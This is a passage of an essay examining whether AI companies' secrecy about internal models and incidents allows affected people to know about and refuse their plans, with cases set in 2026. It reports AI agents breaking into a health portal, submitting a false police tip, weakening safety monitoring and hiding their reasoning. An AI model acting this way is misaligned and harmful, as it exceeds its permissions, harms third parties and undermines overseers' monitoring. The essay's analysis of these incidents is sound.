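People cannot refuse a capability they have not heard of, so a model that a company keeps completely secret fails the knowledge condition. Disclosure at release comes too late for people to object to earlier internal deployment. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, but OpenAI published it on 17 November, when it released the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly criticizes the law, which mostly imposes obligations on developers when they release a system and requires little disclosure before that. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* proposes that companies disclose breakthrough capabilities as soon as they discover them.

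OpenAI has disclosed some information about an internal model. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which charts how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as the internal model.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, which researchers call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Give a model the words "I really like" and note the probability it assigns to the word that actually comes next, such as "chocolate". Do this throughout a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

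*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of words or word fragments predicted, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the right one. A lower loss means better predictions. Raising *e* to the power −*L* turns the loss back into a typical probability.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%.

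In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the evaluator METR used the figures to estimate how fast pretraining is improving. It fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, leaving out the internal one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February, seven times faster. At the new rate, the loss falls by almost 0.08 in six months, compared with 0.011 at the old rate. That is about as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This supports Patel's point about the gap. If OpenAI held a model back today for as long as it held GPT-4, the public could be missing a much larger advance.

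But the loss is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI improved its models in that time mainly through later stages of training, especially by teaching them to reason, and an outsider who watched only the loss would have missed nearly all of that improvement. Companies also divide text into fragments differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Toby Ord suspects that the sudden acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small.

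Also, no one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the chart. Someone who knows that a model has a loss of 0.70 still does not know whether it could break into a hospital's computers. OpenAI cannot infer this from the loss either, but it can test its internal model and find out. So the public faces some opacity, which OpenAI shares, and some secrecy, which OpenAI could end by publishing the test results.

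People still learned from the disclosure that a stronger model existed and that pretraining had sped up, neither of which they could have learned from the products on sale. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. He thinks these would be useful even if nobody could compare them across companies, because each series would show how fast that company was moving.

### Does the plan depend on secrecy?

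A borrower who makes a false promise needs the lender not to know it is false, but it is less clear that an AI company needs the public not to know about its internal models. A useful check, from Korsgaard, is whether the company could still carry out its plan if the people affected knew about it and could stop it.

A company apparently would not have to stop using an unreleased model just because outsiders knew about it, since the model can write the same training code either way. The companies have revealed a good deal without having to abandon their plans. Anthropic told the public about the Riemann proof, and OpenAI published a test score and a loss for internal models. Pachocki wrote that the loss figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

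The companies have reasons to become more secretive. Stix and colleagues expect the first company to build AI that matches human abilities to gain an enormous advantage. A company that thinks it is ahead may therefore stop releasing its best models, so that rivals cannot use them, and stop talking about them, so that rivals do not speed up. The public's ignorance would then be a side effect of secrecy aimed at rivals. The company could largely avoid this by announcing what a model can do without revealing how it made the model, though the announcement might still help rivals.

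Patel describes a more troubling motive. If every release threatens more people's jobs, companies may fear a backlash from voters or the government, and may prefer to carry on "behind closed doors". They would then be hiding the models to prevent objections, and their plan would depend on secrecy, as the borrower's does. This is a prediction, and Patel does not show that any company has acted for this reason.

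Internal documents would be the best evidence of why a company withheld a result. A memo might show that the company feared a rival would copy it, a criminal would use it, or the public would be alarmed. The pattern of disclosure is also evidence. A company that announces an advance in mathematics within days but says nothing for months about a similar advance in hacking might be worried about misuse. That worry explains keeping the details secret better than it explains hiding the fact that the advance happened.

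Leaks provide another kind of evidence, because they show how a company behaves once people know what it kept secret. A company whose secrecy was incidental can confirm the facts and continue, while one whose plan depended on secrecy has to deny them or change the plan. The Axios report was a leak, and in the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denies having much stronger models. This is modest evidence that secrecy about the models' existence is incidental, though secrecy about how they behave in tests may not be.

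The other half of Korsgaard's check concerns power, and here the companies' openness proves less, because a company may talk freely about its internal models knowing that nobody can make it stop using them. Incidental secrecy also fails O'Neill's knowledge condition, but the motive affects the company's defence. A company that does not need the secrecy has little excuse for it, because it could tell people and carry on with the plan.

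### A waiting period or a public release first

Two recent proposals would restrict the use of new models to build their successors. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that has trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the waiting period much longer. Amodei calls this a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

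Patel supports the idea but wants to amend it so that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. The company could take as long as it liked to make the model safe before releasing it. In his example, Anthropic could not use its Mythos model for AI research unless it had also released Fable, the public version.

Amodei's waiting period would mainly help with the refusal condition, because it creates a time when somebody could object before the company goes further. But unless the government also gets the power to block models, the company would wait and then proceed. The period would do little for the knowledge condition, because a company could spend all 90 days testing a model that the public had never heard of. Amodei would also require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, but people would want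 to know about the danger before an incident.

Patel's amendment would mainly help with the knowledge condition. Millions of people could try the model, and independent researchers could look for problems the company had missed. Patel also hopes public use would make governments pay attention. But he would let the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. People could not then test the ability that makes internal deployment most dangerous. They would also be learning about the existing model, while the plan they need to judge concerns its successor.

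Under a release-first rule, a company eager to start the 90-day clock might release a model before its safeguards were ready, and the people exposed to misuse would not have agreed to that either. Patel answers that a company with such poor safeguards should not be using the model to build anything. This is persuasive if the model might deceive its developers, but less so if the only danger is that strangers might misuse it.

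A related proposal would give outsiders a record of unreleased models without requiring a release. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the blogger annawang (2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, which might start at 10 and rise to 90. The auditor could allow early use of one version in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. But the public would learn nothing from the hash unless the auditor also announced what the model could do.

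None of these waiting periods would leave much time for a public decision. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they do not independently confirm each other. If they are roughly right, a legislature would have to act unusually fast to use the extra time.

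The proposals also don't give people a right to refuse the whole plan. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His waiting period is meant to make development safer while it continues. Like the mugger's victim who gets to keep half his money, someone who objects to any company building superintelligence would get a slower version of the same plan.

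### Employees who know about the danger

Employees can tell the public about an internal model when their company does not. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. If they refused, they risked losing equity they had already earned.

The people who left knew what OpenAI was asking, but refusing could be extremely expensive, as it was for the moneylender's debtor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, declined to sign and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. Because those who signed were also banned from mentioning the agreement, others might reasonably have inferred that a former researcher who said nothing about safety had no serious concerns, when in fact he had signed away his right to express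 them.

After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the threat to do so should not have been in its documents. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its departing staff had signed promises not to criticise it, and said it would not enforce these against people raising safety concerns.

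In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had substantial private information about the dangers of their systems and only weak obligations to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal. The signatories asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to encourage open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to alert the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

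Staff can now speak more freely about the danger in general. In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies signed another open letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Fist and Khan, who write about technology policy, count more than 1,300 signatories, a hundred times as many as in 2024, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. Legislators have also given some AI whistleblowers legal protection. In November even Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for publishing its loss figures, adding that this was more than Anthropic had done.

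It is still much harder for employees to reveal what a particular model has done than to sign an open letter, which discloses no company secrets and which a company can easily endorse. The anonymous sources who told Axios about models that hide their reasoning gave the public a reason to ask questions. But people would need details of the tests to judge whether the companies should keep using those models, and for the most part only the companies can release those details.

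## AI incidents that developers reported late, missed or could not explain

In 2026 AI models caused several incidents on other people's computers, and the people affected often heard about them weeks or months later. Most of these models were working as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps, such as visiting websites and running code, without a person approving each step. A developer may report an incident late because it is being secretive or because it has not noticed what its agent did, and even after noticing, it may be unable to explain it. O'Neill's test applies to the principles people act on, so it is harder to apply to a company that does not know what happened or why than to one that keeps quiet.

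### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

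OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It said that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and had read parts of the server's internal files. It had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records, and it offered the agency a briefing. But it sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not look at it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

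The government made the breach public in late September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also told Sam Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told Services Australia, and that is secrecy, whatever the reason. Security researchers often keep a flaw quiet to give the software maker time to fix it. Google's Project Zero, for example, tells the maker straight away and normally allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. OpenAI's silence left the agency with a security hole that it did not know about and that anyone else could have found.

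The email also shows that sending someone information is different from informing them, as O'Neill and Manson argued about medical consent. OpenAI used an address that the agency provides for such messages, so it was not hiding anything at that point. But its agent had broken into a national health agency's computers, and OpenAI could have telephoned. The government caused some of the later delay, and its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

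### The false murder tip

On 18 July Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness who had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but had not told it to leave forms alone.

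An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police. The police email system marked it as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its test records on 28 September and shut down the test, but did not tell the police until 7 October. In a statement, the department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

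Both delays had two parts, and the companies were keeping a secret only in the second.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer knew | by 12 August | 28 September |
| Developer told the agency | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days before the developer knew | up to 54 | 72 |
| Days it knew and said nothing | at least 29 | 9 |

Anthropic says it told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". As Novaknown points out, it knew enough on 28 September to stop the test. It could have sent the police a short warning that day and the details later. Anthropic had reported other incidents in stages that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and in September it added a fourth that it had missed in its first search.

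*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, described the tip together with other cases, such as a model getting around a fee to reach data. Anthropic said the impact had been minimal and that it publishes such reports because it thinks transparency about its models' behaviour is important. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are better reasons for leaving something out than commercial sensitivity, because the omission protects those the incidents affected.

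The impact in Philadelphia was minimal partly because a spam filter caught the tip. If it had reached detectives, they might have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist. Under O'Neill's test, this luck does not count in Anthropic's favor.

### Missing an incident in the records

The Philadelphia tip was in Anthropic's records for 72 days before anyone there noticed it. The text was in plain English, and anyone who read it would have seen the problem at once. Anthropic had been reviewing old tests since July, but it had started with the ones it considered most dangerous.

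Anthropic has far more transcripts, or records of what its models wrote and did, than people could read. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched them for break-ins by its models. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three incidents that it reported in July. In August, while collecting material for METR to review, its staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which would take a person more than 900 years to read at one a minute, day and night. It used an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million and had Claude review those. Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

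The victim of an AI incident sometimes notices it before the developer does. In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack on Hugging Face until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. Until it noticed, OpenAI could not have warned anyone about the attack.

### Why developers cannot fully read a model's reasoning

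On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had recently weakened the company's safety monitoring. It suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent in following instructions, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The problem was therefore OpenAI's inability to explain the behaviour, rather than secrecy or a failure to notice it.

When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty instruction, because a person wrote it. A language model instead consists of a vast quantity of numbers, which its developers adjust by an automatic process, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well and completes tasks. The developers can look up every number and record every calculation and still not know why the model misbehaved, much as a doctor could have a recording of every electrical signal in a patient's brain and not know why the patient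 lied.

Researchers have learned to interpret some of these calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. So a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when it has no reason to mislead. The researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

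A quicker way to investigate is to read the reasoning that most advanced models write out before they answer or act. Developers search this reasoning for signs of trouble, but it can leave out what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models questions along with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. According to Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage* (2026), Anthropic found signs in February 2026 that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, made some of its decisions outside its visible reasoning.

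Developers also can't simply train a model to write honest notes. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalising a model whenever its notes revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. They reported in 2025 that the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan.

These experiments used older models, and the methods have improved since, but the problem remained in late 2026. OpenAI could not explain the behavior of the agents that weakened its monitoring, even though it had full access to them. The insiders who spoke to Axios in November said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning.

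The explanations that companies do offer can be shallow. Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its October report to "persistence", which it defines as working around a restriction instead of stopping (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). This definition describes what the model does, which is useful for spotting the next case, but doesn't explain why the model does it. Anthropic seems to recognise this, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that lasting progress also requires understanding how such behaviour arises.

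### Can the test fault ignorance?

Anthropic had no maxim about sending false tips to the police, so O'Neill's test seems to have nothing to apply to. The same is true of the mistake behind the four break-ins. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the tests wrongly and the models were online.

The law of negligence handles such cases more easily. Under it, people can be at fault for taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken, even if they never thought about the danger. O'Neill's test gives no grounds for faulting a pure slip, so anyone who thinks that a careless mistake wrongs its victims needs another principle to explain why.

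Ignorance often results from an earlier choice, though, and the test can be applied to that choice. The philosopher Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. If he is to blame, it is for failing to read the journal. If he had decided not to keep up with research, O'Neill could ask whether his patients had any chance to know about that decision and refuse it.

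OpenAI chose to let an agent without the usual safeguards use the internet, and Anthropic chose to send a model to random websites and did not look closely at the results until much later. Neither company intended the incidents that followed, but O'Neill holds people responsible for the predictable results of what they do.

The Philadelphia tip in particular was not predictable, but rare events become likely when a company runs agents on a huge scale. If one run in a million did something harmful on a real website, a billion runs would produce about a thousand such incidents. The companies also had warnings. Anthropic traced the incidents it knew of in August partly to its models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, a tendency it had described when it released earlier models. Novaknown relays reports that Anthropic's agents sent 19 incomplete visa applications to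 the US State Department in August, after the company had disclosed the first three break-ins. The State Department processed none of the applications.

So the test can fault a developer for an incident it missed, if missing some incidents was a predictable result of how it chose to work. The fault is less serious than hiding a known incident, because the developer was not withholding anything it knew from the victims. It would be more serious if the developer had avoided looking so that it would have nothing to report.

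A developer that does not understand its agents has a better defence if it admits this. When OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, it gave the public the most important fact it had. Before the incident, OpenAI might have had no idea that its agents would weaken its monitoring. But if it continued to use them afterwards, it would know that they might do so again for reasons it didn't understand, and an honest account of its policy would have to include that.

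### Could people agree to such a policy?

Suppose a developer announced, "We let our agents act on the open internet. We can't always explain what they do, our monitoring will miss some of it, and we will tell you what we find." This policy would still work after the announcement, unlike a false promise, and people could decide whether to accept it.

Employers do not need this kind of consent from the public to use human workers, even though they cannot read their workers' minds. We have long experience of what people tend to do and why, and employees know that they could lose their jobs or go to prison. Even so, if a guard switched off the alarm and nobody could establish why, his employer would probably take him off guard duty until it knew more. A developer can likewise restrict an agent that it does not understand. The case for doing so is strongest when the agent has interfered with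 the monitoring, because monitoring makes it tolerable to use a system that nobody can read.

People have to know about a policy before they can consent to it, even if it is one they could accept. OpenAI's customers can decide not to use its agents, but Services Australia was not a customer and did not know that an agent was coming. Anthropic picked websites at random, so their owners had no warning and no chance to object. The Philadelphia police's form was meant for people who knew something about a murder, which weakens the argument Anthropic might make that anyone who puts a form on a public website invites strangers to fill it in.

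Anthropic could have run its test without keeping the website owners ignorant, by asking some of them for permission or building copies of their websites. The Straits Times reports that in October the company cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had apparently decided that it could do without the access for a while. The earlier policy therefore fails O'Neill's test because the company left out the people affected when it could have included them, which is less sinister than making a false promise.

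### What a prompt report can and cannot restore

If a developer reports an incident within hours, the victims gain some control over what happens next, though they still cannot refuse what has already happened. Philadelphia's police could not decline a tip that was already in their records, but detectives could delete it before anyone acted on it. Services Australia could have started to repair its portal in mid-August instead of mid-September. An honest warning after the Trinity test would have helped the people living nearby in the same way.

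A report also lets people object to the next run, which matters more for the refusal condition. If an agency tells a developer to keep its agents away and the developer does so, the agency's refusal has worked. This depends on the developer being willing to listen, or on somebody being able to force it to. Anthropic ended the Philadelphia test nine days before the police knew about it. That was right, but it was the company's own decision, and the police would have had no obvious way to end the test if Anthropic had wanted to continue.

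The public can also react to incidents it hears about. According to Information Age, the Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation, which it plans to introduce in 2027. Voters could influence that law only because the breach became public, but laws that require companies to report incidents may require them to tell only a government.

All of this assumes that the people affected survive the incident and can still change the policy that led to it, as the police and the Medicare agency could. If an incident killed millions of people, or humans permanently lost control of an AI system, even an immediate and completely honest report would leave people with little or nothing to refuse. For such risks, the developer would have to tell people beforehand, while they could still stop it from using its agents, that it cannot fully read or monitor them.

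## Risk information given to governments but not to the public

Laws on AI risk often require developers to give a government office information they need not give the public. This gets the information out of the company, but O'Neill's test concerns everyone a plan closely affects, and an official who reads a confidential report is only one of those people. The government built the bomb tested at Trinity and knew more about it than anyone else, but that knowledge did not help the families living downwind.

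People sometimes let someone else learn a fact and act on it for them. For example, a trade union's negotiator may read an employer's accounts in confidence and then reject a pay offer on behalf of members who have never seen the figures. The members chose her and can replace her, and the employer needs her agreement. If she could read the accounts but could not reject the offer, her knowledge would do the members little good.

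Elected representatives have been in that weaker position. In July 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about secret surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The rules barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to fully evaluate the activities, "much less endorse" them. The surveillance continued, and most Americans learned of it from *The New York Times* more than two years later. Telling a government can substitute for telling the public only if officials can act on what they learn and the public can hold them to account for it.

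### What companies must publish and what only officials see

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

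The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce such risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

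The law gives the public the least information about models that a company uses only internally, which are also the hardest to learn about in other ways. The company's framework must cover these models, but the company sends the results to California's Office of Emergency Services, in summaries that it writes itself. It sends them every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes this as a duty to report catastrophic risk assessments to the state, but the state receives only summaries. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

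The same office receives reports of "critical safety incidents", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody is hurt, so the Medicare breach and the false murder tip probably would not have qualified. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

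SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report dangers to regulators or employers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It does not protect employees who go to a newspaper. *A Right to Warn*, signed by AI company staff, had asked for that protection in cases where other channels had failed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version is close to California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, however. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, rather than the attorney general, will receive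 developers' safety reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make its own rules, so it could later ask developers for more.

Officials in the European Union see more than their American counterparts under either law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. A company that signs must give the European Commission's AI Office a full safety report on each of its most powerful models before putting it on the market. It must also estimate how likely and how severe each major harm is, so the AI Office may hold estimates of a kind that companies rarely publish. The public gets a summary without sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce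 the risks.

### Models that the US government sees first

The US federal government can examine the models themselves. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how officials got much the same result by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

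In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose information about the framework. A month later, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them. By his account, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and its reasons for keeping this quiet are not entirely clear. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

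This review could protect people in a way that a confidential summary cannot, because the agency can reject a dangerous model. But outsiders do not know what standard the rejected models failed to meet. The government might have stopped a model because the model could help somebody make a weapon, or because the government wanted to use it before anyone else could. If the agency kept its reasons secret, outsiders could not tell which of these was true.

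### The weaknesses in encryption

The NSA is also central to a harder case, in which publishing everything the companies know could hurt the people it was meant to inform. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

Much of this cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. In RSA, a widely used method, a computer multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who could work out the primes could read messages meant for that computer. According to the companies, the weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers.

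VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The companies have not broken the encryption, he writes, but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The public first heard about the problem on 2 December. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) quote a statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

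The companies have a strong reason for withholding their methods. If they published a working attack now, criminals and foreign spies could use it against hospitals and banks that had not finished replacing their encryption. A software company can often repair an ordinary flaw in weeks, but replacing encryption means changing equipment and programs all over the world. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Hospital patients and bank customers do not need to know the method to protect themselves.

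Keeping the existence of the weakness secret for months is harder to justify. The NSA warned in its December advisory, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A lawyer who sent a confidential file in September may therefore have exposed it to a government that will be able to read it in 2030. An earlier warning would have given her a chance to use a service with post-quantum encryption. Officials needed some time to confirm the discovery and write useful advice, but outsiders can't tell whether they took longer than that, because the companies have also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. Publishing the dates might help a rival work out how capable a model has to be to find such weaknesses, but it would also let the public judge whether the companies and the government waited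 too long.

Officials have not said which methods are weak, either. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency refused to identify them. In a post that Tsai quotes, Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a private briefing, advised people to assume that the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A hospital's technicians can learn from this advice what to replace, while attackers learn little about where to look because those two families protect so much of the internet.

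Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published a different result, about the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. The government's silence also left many people unsure whether the warning referred to it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the experts who know the answer are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, and that everyone else has to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs". The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

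### Should the research stop?

The government wanted companies to pause research as well as stay silent. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story of 7 December, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Two people familiar with the matter said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei, writing a day earlier, was unsure whether every company had complied.

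The joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause. It defends testing models' ability to break codes as "best practice" and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the Reuters sources are right, two companies had already stopped their research when they published this argument. They said nothing false, but a reader could easily have concluded that the research was continuing.

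*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing an attack while people are still replacing the encryption, but objects to slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so if friendly researchers stop trying, everyone else learns less about which methods are safe. Goldwasser also argues that mathematical discoveries do not stay inside one country or a few companies. Fortune discloses beside the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on them.

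The history of the Data Encryption Standard partly supports Goldwasser. While designing it in 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After talking to the NSA, they kept the method secret and built the standard to resist it. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. Others did find it, as Goldwasser would predict, but it stayed secret for about 16 years, and the public had a stronger cipher in the meantime. AI will probably make such rediscoveries much faster.

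Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work. A pause would reduce that risk because there would be no new results to steal, but it would do harm if a foreign laboratory was about to find the same weakness anyway. Whether the pause protects people therefore depends on how far behind the foreign laboratories are, and the officials who know most about that have not told the public.

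The NSA is also an awkward representative for the public. It advises Americans on protecting their communications but also reads other people's, so it could benefit from a weakness in common encryption. There is no evidence that it has exploited this weakness, but cryptographers have distrusted the agency since at least 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that it had planted a weakness in a standard method for generating random numbers. Soghoian describes the NSA as "generally mistrusted", but also finds that it has been the most useful source of technical information about the new discoveries.

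### Kant's publicity principle

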